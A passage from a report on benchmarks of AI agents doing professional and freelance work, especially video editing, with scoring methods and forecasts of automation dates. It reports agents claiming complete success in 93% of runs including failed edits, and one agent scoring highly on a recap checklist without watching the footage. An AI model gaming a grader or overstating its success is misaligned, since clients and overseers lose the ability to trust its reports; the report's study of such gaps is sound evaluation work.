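Patwardhan and colleagues did include checking in a similar estimate for GDPval. The average task took $361 of a professional's time, while GPT-5's attempt cost less than a dollar. But an expert needed $86 of time to review the attempt, and they assumed the expert would have to redo the task in the 61% of cases where the AI's version wasn't good enough, which brings the total to about $307. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professional before review and rework, but only 1.18 times cheaper once they were included. The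 estimate probably understates the savings somewhat, since an expert can often repair a weak draft without starting again. It also leaves out the cost of any serious mistake the expert misses.

The Remote Labor Index also uses an *Elo* score, which works like a chess rating. Graders compare two agents' deliverables for the same project and say which is closer to acceptable. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and the researchers fix the human level at 1,000. Manus scored 509. Elo is useful when nearly every agent fails nearly every project, because it can show improvement in work that is still unacceptable, such as a bad animation. Clients don't pay for that improvement, however, so Elo measures progress but gives little evidence of whether agents can replace human workers.

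### When an AI does the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. The researchers built a judge from a leading AI agent, which opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. Human graders had passed 3.3% of the deliverables from four older systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), and the researchers set the judge's threshold so that it passed about the same share of them.

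In July 2026 they reported how the same judge had graded two newer models that it had not seen before.

| System | Automation rate from people | Automation rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But its grades showed the automation rate rising more than fivefold between the older systems and GPT-5.5, while the human grades showed it not quite doubling.

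One project helps explain the error. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally make such pictures, called renders, from a 3D model, so that they show the room as designed. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture might be impressed. To find the problem, the grader has to open the model in a 3D program and inspect the geometry. The Center for AI Safety says that current agents are worst at operating professional software, a weakness the judge shared with the agent it was grading.

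This would also explain why the judge did well on older models. Their work often had obvious faults, so a superficial inspection was enough. Newer models avoid many of those faults, and a larger share of the remaining ones are inside the project files. One render isn't enough to show that this caused the whole overestimate, but it is a good reason to recalibrate an automated judge against human graders for every new generation of models.

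GDPval also has an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them. The Center for AI Safety's results suggest that this gap could widen as models improve.

### The scores so far

All three benchmarks show large gains, although they began at different times and measure different things.

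| Benchmark and measure | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| | July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, full pass rate | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% |
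| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, full pass rate | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% |

On GDPval, the best model went from roughly level with professionals to well ahead of them in less than a year. Scores varied between developers. In the comparison OpenAI published in April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

A score near 85% leaves limited room for improvement, and newer results often come from harder or different versions of the test. By November 2026 OpenAI was using an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on it. Without a starting score, readers can't tell how either model compares with a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs another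 version that produces Elo scores. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too soon, since it took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more slowly at first. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Opus 4.5 at 3.75% and Opus 4.6 at 4.17%, followed by the jump to Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the first published figure for Fable 5 as 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its score would have dropped to 14.6%. Its final score was 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects.

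Scale Labs gives no margin of error for these scores. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% range would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and about 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise between them is therefore much too large to be luck, but the gap between Manus and Grok 4 in October 2025 was a single project. The July leaderboard predates Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so 15.8% probably underestimates what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

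Agents' Last Exam changed its task set between measurements, which inflates the apparent gain. On the archived leaderboard for the first version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of 147 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%. On the newer set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, they pass 43.4% and 42.6%. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is a fairer estimate of progress than the rise from 24.0% to 45.9%, though it also compares slightly different task sets.

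Partial credit makes the results look even stronger. Gemini 4 Carbon's average mark on v1.1 was 77.4% with partial credit. OpenAI also used partial credit when it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. IBTimes UK adds that the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had worked on them, so the two averages covered slightly different sets of tasks.

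Developers of new benchmarks usually look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score may mainly reflect when and why someone built the test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx* around fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* in November 2026, months after GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% on GDPval.

### How much of the rise belongs to the models

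The leaderboards list models by name, but each score also depends on the harness, the budget and any extra help from the researchers. On the Remote Labor Index, all three changed between October 2025 and July 2026.

| | First tests | July 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Mostly a general command-line program or Scale AI's own computer-use program | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, with control of a desktop added |
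| Budget per project | Up to $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | The agent's own | A second agent reviews the work and the first revises it |

In the newer tests, each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video. It could also use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

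The second agent is a critic that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and says the critic improves results. It doesn't report scores for the same model with and without the critic, so the size of the gain is unknown.

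The harness can affect a model's score. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop, but that is a difference of only two projects and could be chance. Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence from Agents' Last Exam. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding program. GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Switching to GPT-5.5 more than tripled the Codex score, to 24.0%, but raised the OpenClaw score only to 21.1%.

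The choice of model still generally mattered more than the choice of harness. Sun and colleagues estimate that it produced about three times as much variation among well-built systems. On the Remote Labor Index, the best evidence that the models themselves improved is the comparison between Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, and Fable 5, which scored 15.8%. Both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per unit of text, and the researchers chose both budgets so that most projects would finish before the money ran out. The model therefore probably accounts for most of the gain. The earlier rise from Manus's 2.5% to Opus 4.8's 8.3% is much harder to attribute, because the model, harness, budget and checking all changed.

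Clients have no reason to care whether better work comes from the model or the software around it, but the cost matters to them. Fable 5's spending limit is $150 per project, and the median project originally cost $200. If a project used the full $150, the client would save $50 at the median price and nothing if a freelancer would do the work for $150.

Simple instructions can also raise a score without any change to the model. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look for mistakes before submitting them, and had it choose the best of four attempts. It then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. Its rate against the professionals rose by about five points.

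## What AI agents can and cannot do in video editing

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index contain only a little video work, so their overall scores are weak evidence about editors. Two other benchmarks focus almost entirely on video editing. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks editing into four kinds of exercise, while *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) uses whole assignments, from raw footage to finished film. The best agents scored 31% on the first and 27% on the second. They usually followed written instructions and delivered a clean file, but editors who compared the Timeline-Bench agents' work with a professional's preferred the professional's about five times in six.

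### Editing without watching the footage

An editor who receives four hours of interviews for a sixty-second commercial first watches them, noting the usable lines and things a transcript would miss, such as a customer who looks uneasy while praising the product. They arrange the best lines into a rough cut, watch it, move things around and watch it again. Then they adjust each join by a few frames until the rhythm feels right. Music, colour and titles usually come late, followed by a last check and the export. *It's Time for Agentic Video Editing*, by the venture capital firm a16z, repeats a rule of thumb that editing takes 80% of the time and energy in video production.

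a16z argues that AI can take over some of this work because vision models can now watch and understand huge amounts of video. But most of the agents in these two benchmarks never played the footage. They worked by typing commands, often to FFmpeg, a free program that cuts, joins and converts video files. For the commercial, an agent would typically:

1. transcribe the interviews, which gives it the words and the time of each one;
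2. save stills from the footage and tile them into contact sheets, which it looks at as pictures;
3. write a list of which seconds of which clip go where;
4. run commands that build the film from the list;
5. take stills and sound measurements from the result, and fix any faults it finds.

Gupta and colleagues classified 111,636 actions taken by the 15 agents that worked this way. The agents spent 54% of their actions examining the source material, 17% checking their own output and only 9% building the film. They produced their first version 72% to 90% of the way through a run, after doing 98% of their examination of the footage. An agent therefore makes nearly all its decisions before there is a film to look at, while a human editor learns a lot from early versions that don't work.

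When the agents opened a file to look at it, they opened a still or a contact sheet 83% of the time. At one still per second, four hours of interviews become 14,400 pictures, which leave out 23 of every 24 frames. An agent can see from these who is on screen and what they are wearing, but can't tell whether a camera movement is smooth or a cut lands on the beat. The agents got the sound mostly as transcripts and volume levels, which gave them a customer's words but little information about her delivery.

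Agents can still accomplish a lot with stills and text. In one AgenticVBench task, someone had swapped two stretches of a four-minute Formula 1 broadcast, and the agent had to find and fix the error. Claude Opus 4.7 made a contact sheet of 240 stills and saw nothing wrong. It then transcribed the commentary, enlarged the on-screen leaderboard, and noticed that the lap count and the order of the drivers jumped out of sequence. It put the two stretches back in order in 18 minutes, for about $4.47.

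### Four exercises from the editing room

Cao and colleagues developed their 100 tasks with 20 people from film studios, AI film studios, video AI companies and independent production. They tested seven models in 20 model-harness combinations and ran each three times. The scores below come from the project's home page, AgenticVBench's *The first benchmark to test AI agent's video editing capability* (2026).

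| Exercise | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Best agent | Human editors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Choose the clip that fits each shot of a storyboard, and join them | 18 | 38% | 81% | 43 |
| Repair | Find and fix a fault in a finished video | 18 | 30% | 88% | 59 |
| Sequencing | Put shuffled clips back in story order | 28 | 29% | 90% | 61 |
| Repurposing | Turn a long video into a trailer, recap or social media clip | 36 | 30% | 95% | 65 |

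The best single agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, averaged 31.0% over the four exercises, compared with 88.5% for the human editors.

These percentages are not shares of tasks completed. In assembly, an agent that picked clips at random would get some right, so the score subtracts the effect of luck:

score = (*r* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *r* is the share of storyboard slots the agent fills correctly and *k* is the number of candidate clips for each slot. An agent that gets three of four slots right, with three candidates each, scores (0.75 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.625. Random choice scores 0 on average and a perfect storyboard scores 1. With three candidates per slot, the best agent's score of 38% corresponds to choosing the right clip for about 59% of the slots, and people's 81% corresponds to about 87%.

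The wrong candidates in assembly are AI-made copies of the right clip with one feature changed, such as the camera angle or the size of the subject in the frame. Human editors look at these features when they match clips to a storyboard, but the agents relied on the written description of each shot. When the researchers removed the descriptions, the top agents' average score fell by 27 points, while removing the instructions about camera movement changed it by only one point.

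Small ordering mistakes lower the sequencing score sharply. The score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: how close the clips are to their right positions, the largest share of clips that are in the right relative order, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are correct. An agent that orders eight clips correctly except for swapping the fourth and fifth scores 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.57, or about 47%. An agent that scores 29% may therefore have most of the story in order. But human editors scored 90% under the same rule, so it doesn't explain the gap between them and the agents.

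### Why the agents failed the exercises

In repurposing tasks, 83% of the failures that Cao and colleagues classified came from losing track of long material. Agents used up their allowance transcribing the whole source or saving stills from it, and never got to the edit. In repair tasks, 65% of failures were errors about time. The agent delivered a working video but cut the wrong stretch, often 15 to more than 100 seconds off. Other agents missed a fault in the sound or invented a scene that wasn't there.

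The average repair score rose by only 13 points when the agents were told where the fault was. They still had to correct colour, sharpen a blurred picture or clean up a recording, and they often did that badly too. Giving them a paragraph describing the story raised sequencing scores by 22 points, but those scores were still far below human level.

Some of the failures may be due to the test's time limit. The agents had 30 minutes for each task, although the tasks would take a person between half an hour and a week. A longer limit would probably have helped some of the agents that ran out of time before they began to edit. It might not have improved quality much, because agents that took longer on Timeline-Bench, which allows five hours, did no better.

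The home page attributes the human scores to experts, but the people who did the tasks were not the 20 professionals who had helped design them. According to the paper, the participants came from university film programmes. They did only a sample of the tasks, and the human score for each task was the median of three editors' scores. Working professionals might have scored higher or lower, but they seem very unlikely to have scored low enough to close the 57-point gap.

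A larger worry is that an agent can score well on the repurposing checklist with very little editing. One task asked for a sixty-second recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy about a housewife and an alien. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the narration from the brief alone and took four clips from fixed points in the film. For music, it played three electronic tones together. It saved some stills but never opened them, so it made the recap without seeing any of the film. The run took eight minutes and cost about 20 cents, and Cao and colleagues describe it as the highest-scoring attempt at repurposing by any agent. They present it as an example of a recurring pattern, but it also suggests that the 30% figure for this exercise is too generous.

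### Whole assignments

Timeline-Bench comes closer to what clients pay for. Gupta and colleagues bought 11 of its 56 projects from EditStock, which sells practice footage, and took 15 from Cinestudy, a site with free editing exercises. They commissioned the other 30 from a professional editing agency. One project, Klug Brand Story, is almost the same as the commercial described above. It is a sixty-second video built around interviews and cut from about four hours of footage. Another is a travel commercial made from 603 photographs and 15 seconds of film. Most projects are smaller, with a median of 12 minutes of footage, and the finished videos last between 25 seconds and about five minutes.

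An agent *resolves* an assignment only if its video passes every test.

| Kind of test | Number | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 per assignment | The file exists, and its picture, length and sound match the brief |
| Content | 6 per assignment | No gross faults, such as a film that is more than half silent, a picture frozen for over 60% of the running time, or more than a second of repeated footage |
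| Brief | 1 to 6 per assignment, 180 in all | Explicit requirements, such as a line someone must speak or scenes that must come in a certain order |
| Quality | 1 per assignment | The edit is at least as good as the professional's |

Programs run most of these checks, for instance by transcribing the video to see whether it includes the required line. Quality needs human judgement, so the researchers hired 43 video editors to compare the agents' work with the human-made reference deliverables. The editors saw the two versions in random order, with one line about the audience and purpose, and could answer only after both had played to the end. Three editors judged each of 863 pairs. Editors preferred the human edit in 83.5% of the 2,582 usable judgements and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no real preference in the rest.

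The quality test extends these judgements to future agents. Three AI models score each video from 1 to 10, and the researchers put the three sets of scores on a common scale and average them. An agent's edit passes if its average score beats that of the professional's edit by a set margin. The researchers chose the margins so that agents' edits pass about as often as human editors had rated them at least as good as the professional's.

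| Agent | Assignments resolved | 95% range | Human win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with editing advice | 15 of 56 (26.8%) | 16% to 40% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 13 (23.2%) | 13% to 36% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, without advice | 12 (21.4%) | 12% to 34% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, working through an editing program's screen | 2 (3.6%) | 0% to 12% | 8.2% |
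| Average of all 16 agents | 14.0% | 12% to 16% | 16.5% |

Each agent tried each assignment once, so its score could be off by about 11 points either way, and the order of the top three means very little. The editing advice was 1,909 words of general notes on reading a brief, planning a cut and reviewing it. The gain of three assignments could easily be luck, and the editors hardly liked the results any better. Any benefit from the notes was much smaller than what a good mentor would hope to give a junior editor.

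The low score of the agent that worked through the screen is much less likely to be luck. That agent used DaVinci Resolve, a professional editing program, with a mouse and keyboard but no command line. It couldn't hear anything, and it missed 41.5% of the spoken lines that briefs required. In 18.5% of its losing edits, editors complained of leftovers such as clapperboards, crew talk or repeated takes. It also cost about $42 per assignment, while the version that typed commands cost about $9.

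In autumn 2026, agents edited best when they avoided the software that human editors use. An agent that works with FFmpeg produces scripts and a video file, but no timeline project that another editor could revise. Timeline-Bench grades only the video, so the agent loses no points for the missing project. The same is true on the Remote Labor Index.

### Why clean edits still lose

The 16 agents failed 771 of their 896 attempts. In 562 of those failures, or 73%, the video passed every delivery, content and brief test and failed only on quality. The other 209 failed an earlier test, including 33 attempts that produced no video to judge. The agents therefore usually did what the brief said, and most of the failed edits had no fault that a program could find.

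Editors wrote 1,101 notes explaining why they preferred the human version. Of these, 95% praised something in the human edit, while 44% mentioned a flaw in the agent's. The most common reasons were overall polish (53% of notes), choice of shots (34%), text and graphics (32%), transitions and effects (29%) and story (28%). An AI model sorted the notes into these categories, and a second model sorted a sample of them mostly the same way.

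Measurements of the videos support the notes. The agents changed shots 0.72 times as often as the professionals, so an agent would typically use about 14 shots in a sixty-second commercial where a professional used 20. They also held their longest still shot one and a half times as long. Edits with half the professional's rate of cutting had a win-or-tie rate 6.6 points lower, while faster cutting did not lower the rate. This doesn't prove that more cuts would have helped the slow edits, since an agent that holds a dull shot too long may have chosen the wrong shot.

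Nearly all the agents checked their work before submitting it, but mostly for defects. Only 5.5% of the problems they reported concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' notes. OpenAI's general advice to GPT-5 on GDPval also emphasized defects. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to take stills from any video it made and check whether the picture was corrupted. This would catch a black screen but wouldn't show whether the film was boring.

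The agents also could not tell their good edits from their bad ones. In 93% of runs, the final message claimed complete success. Clients can't rely on that message, so someone who can judge an edit still has to watch every one.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents need to perceive picture and sound directly. If that is the main obstacle, it could disappear fairly soon, because some models can already process video with its soundtrack. The agents' results fit this explanation. They did best on story, which they can follow in a transcript, and worst on graphics and rhythm, which are hard to judge from stills. However, one of the three AI judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watched the videos with sound, and the panel as a whole was still too lenient. Without the margins, it would have passed more of the agents' edits than the human editors did in all four collections of assignments. Better perception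 may therefore not be enough unless the models also get better at judging what viewers will like.

### How far to trust the comparison

The editors in the Timeline-Bench study agreed with each other only weakly. Their *Krippendorff's alpha*, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.10:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance. Judgements that score 0.10 can still be informative because, as with the Remote Labor Index's graders, chance agreement is already high when one answer is so common. If each judgement is counted as either for the human edit (83.5%) or not (16.5%), two editors who answered at random in those proportions would disagree about 28% of the time. An alpha of 0.10 means that the actual editors disagreed about 25% of the time. They clearly shared a preference for the professionals'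 work but didn't agree on which of the agents' edits were the exceptions.

Noise in the judgements largely averages out over the roughly 160 behind each agent's win-or-tie rate, but not for a single video. On individual edits, the AI panel agreed with the majority of editors only slightly more often than chance, about as often as one editor agreed with the others. GPT-6 Astra's 15 resolved assignments are therefore fair evidence of how often it equals a professional, though they don't reliably show which films a client would have liked.

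The professional's version is also just one of many good ways to cut the same footage. Timeline-Bench has no second human editor for comparison, but by the parity calculation in the previous section, an equally good editor would win or tie only a little more than half the time. The best agent's 24.4% is better compared with that rate than with 100%, though it is still far behind, by just under 30 points.

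The quality of the reference deliverables varies, which affects every agent's score. For the Cinestudy projects, a professional editor picked the references from versions people had posted in the site's comments. Agents won or tied 28.7% of judgements on these projects, but only 6.8% on the vertical social media videos, whose references came from the agency. Story scenes may suit the agents better, but the posted versions may also have been easier to beat. Similarly, some of the 35 assignments that no agent resolved may be difficult to edit, while others may have an excellent reference.

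As on GDPval, work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. The median edit that failed on quality fell about one point short of passing on the ten-point scale. The win-or-tie and resolution rates don't measure how many of these edits a client with a small budget would have accepted at about $10 each from the best agent. The share is probably well above 27%, since few of the notes described a fault.

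Of the 43 editors who judged the films, 31 had three years' professional experience or less. They also never saw the briefs, so they judged which film was better to watch, not which one did what the client had asked. More experienced editors might have been harder on the agents' pacing, or more forgiving of a plain but effective edit.

Both benchmarks come from companies, and a company that makes tests can gain attention and customers when famous models fail them. Philo Labs built AgenticVBench, and nine of the benchmark's 20 experts worked at video AI companies. Philo Labs argues that creative work lacks the automatic graders that helped AI improve at math and programming, and it presents the benchmark as a start on building them. Ritivel Labs built Timeline-Bench under the name TensorTest. It has published the briefs, the grading programs and the result of every run, so outsiders can check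 much of the scoring, but only approved research teams can get the footage.

### Results from organisations with other interests

OpenAI has more reason to want models to look capable, but its results for editors were also poor. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied only 17% of comparisons on GDPval's film and video editing tasks and 2% on its audio and video technician tasks, Gizmodo reported. Each figure rests on just 45 comparisons. GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9% overall, but that doesn't show whether editing has improved, because only five of the 220 tasks are for editors. A model could lose every comparison on those five and still score almost 98%.

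One public example from the Remote Labor Index is an animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The client supplied only a recorded voiceover, and the job was to design and animate pictures to go with it, so it tests graphics and timing more than choosing footage. The Center for AI Safety shows frames from versions by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 beside the freelancer's, and finds that movement in the newer models' versions is smoother and fits the voice better. Even so, it judges that no client would accept Fable 5's version as finished work. One advertisement is weak evidence, but the agents in Timeline-Bench were also weakest at graphics.

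### Which parts of editing agents do acceptably

The results are consistent enough to sort the work roughly into what agents can and cannot do. The verdicts in the middle column are judgements and apply to the stronger agents that work from the command line.

| Part of the work | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the right format and length | Acceptable | Only 6 of 863 videos failed a delivery test |
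| Following explicit instructions | Mostly acceptable | 762 of the 863 passed every brief test; agents left out 5.9% of required spoken lines |
| Removing crew talk, clapperboards and spare takes | Mostly acceptable | Editors complained of these in 1.4% of losing edits by the six best agents |
| Building a story from dialogue | Sometimes acceptable | When editors preferred an agent's version, they usually credited the story |
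| Finding and repairing faults | Poor | 30% on AgenticVBench's repair tasks, against 88% for people |
| Choosing shots and setting the pace | Poor | Slower cutting than professionals'; shot choice came up in a third of notes |
| Graphics, transitions, colour and sound design | Poor | Among the most common reasons for preferring the human edit |
| Judging whether the edit is any good | Very poor | Agents claimed success for nearly all the videos that failed a test |

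An agent could therefore already save an editor time on a first assembly of the interviews, particularly if the editor was going to recut it anyway. Using an agent is much riskier for a client who plans to publish its edit unchanged.

Some of these findings may soon be out of date. AgenticVBench tested models that were available by May 2026, and the 16 agents in Timeline-Bench did not include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4. Within Timeline-Bench, newer models tended to do better. In the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, resolved one assignment, while Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved six. Flash was released in September and belongs to a lighter, usually weaker line. GPT-6 Astra resolved 12 assignments, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved ten. Because each agent attempted each assignment only once, these differences are too small to show how fast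 agents are improving at editing.

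## From a rising score to a date

To turn benchmark scores into a date, a forecaster plots each score against the month of the test, chooses a curve that fits the points, and extends it to a target level. The date can depend more on the choice of curve than on the scores. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. One reasonable way of extending that rise reaches 95% in January 2028, and another in mid-2030.

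### Two curves through the same scores

The simplest assumption is that the score gains the same number of percentage points every month. Counting eight months from the end of October 2025 to the start of July 2026, the gain is

(15.8 − 2.5) / 8 = 1.66 points a month.

The score must rise another 34.2 points to reach 50%. At 1.66 points a month, it would get there in 20.6 months, in March 2028. Reaching 95% requires a rise of 79.2 points, which at the same rate would take nearly 48 months, until June 2030.

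A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no score can do. Forecasters therefore often use a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly near zero, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%. It assumes a constant monthly gain in *log-odds*. The odds are the share of projects an agent completes divided by the share it fails, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

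log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the automation rate. A rate of 2.5% gives ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −3.66, and 15.8% gives ln(0.158 / 0.842) = −1.67. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.99 in eight months, or 0.249 a month, so the odds grow by about 28% a month. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, which the curve reaches after 1.67 / 0.249 = 6.7 months, in January 2027. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which it reaches after (2.94 + 1.67) / 0.249 = 18.5 months, in January 2028.

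The logistic curve makes sense if the projects vary smoothly in difficulty. An improving agent would first complete a few easy ones, then many of medium difficulty in quick succession, and finally a few very hard ones. But many projects may depend on the same missing skill, such as operating professional software. In that case, the score might stall for months and then jump when a model learns to use a 3D program properly, which neither curve allows for.

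Either curve can be fitted exactly to any two points, so two scores can't show which is right. Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored 4.17%. For that date, the straight line gives about 8% and the logistic curve a little above 5%, so this third score seems to favour the logistic curve. However, the researchers added the critic and raised the budgets only after that test. If those changes lifted the July scores, the scores would curve upwards even if the models had improved at a steady rate.

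The starting score is also uncertain, since 2.5% is only six projects. If the best agent of October 2025 would have scored 5% with July's tools, budget and critic, then agents have improved more slowly than the scores suggest, and all the projected dates should be later.

| Score assumed for October 2025 | Curve | Reaches 50% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Straight line | March 2028 | June 2030 |
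| 2.5% | Logistic | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5% | Straight line | August 2028 | May 2031 |
| 5% | Logistic | May 2027 | December 2028 |

An extra six projects at the start thus delays the date for 95% by about 11 months on either curve. Both curves also depend on 95% being attainable. Graders might score a second human freelancer well below that. If so, the dates in the 50% column are closer to when AI would match people on these projects.

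### Measuring tasks by how long people take

A percentage score depends heavily on how hard the chosen tasks are, and it cannot exceed 100. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit called the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

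METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals do each task, and the researchers average the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success falling as the human working time rises.
4. They read off the working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

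If an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it completes 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, but an employer who needed 80% reliability could give it only tasks of an hour or less.

The researchers then plot each model's horizon against its release date. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

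Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 160 hours, takes log₂(160 / 27) = 2.6 doublings. That would reach a working month in August 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in May 2028 at the older rate of seven months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling continues, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and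 could make the doubling time wrong.

Real work may also follow a different trend from the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares projections based on METR's tests with records of how agents perform inside AI companies. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the projected lengths are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the material, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam's more serious objection is that the horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the projections, which would make the delay longer every month.

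### Why time horizons fail on freelance projects

An editor might take two or three days, or less than 27 working hours, to cut the sixty-second commercial from four hours of interviews. METR's figure would imply that an agent succeeds at this more than half the time. But the best agent on Timeline-Bench resolved only about a quarter of the assignments, most of which had far less footage.

The Center for AI Safety tried the time-horizon method on the Remote Labor Index, using the freelancers' own working times, and found that it didn't fit. The method works only if models succeed less often as projects get longer, but here their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly.

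With results like these, the calculation gives a meaningless estimate of what the agent can do. For example, if an agent completes 15% of three-hour projects and 17% of thirty-hour projects, the fitted curve slopes upwards and crosses 50% at more than a trillion hours.

The Center for AI Safety gives examples of short tasks that AI agents can't do and long tasks that they can. The explanations in the table are partly inference.

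| Work | For a skilled person | For an agent | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing music | Quick | Out of reach | The musician recognises notes by ear, while agents are poor at listening |
| Playtesting a real-time game | Quick | Out of reach | The agent takes a screenshot, clicks, and takes another, while the game keeps moving |
| Digital art | Hours | Minutes | The artist draws each part, while an image generator produces the whole picture at once |
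| Coding | Hours | Minutes | The agent can often write a program in one go, without looking much up |

The time a person spends on a project mostly depends on how much work it involves. An agent more often fails because it lacks a particular ability, which a short project can require as much as a long one. In video editing, an editor can judge whether a cut lands on the beat in a second or two, but an agent that receives only still images can't.

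The failure may be less complete than it looks. The Remote Labor Index mixes very different kinds of work, and if the long projects include more of what AI is good at, the overall line can be flat even though longer projects are harder within each field. Fable 5 completed only 38 projects, too few to check this field by field. METR has looked at several other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for editing were a thousandth of the horizon for software but doubled just as fast, editing would be ten doublings, or three years, behind, though nobody has shown that editing follows such a trend.

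### Checkable work and work judged by taste

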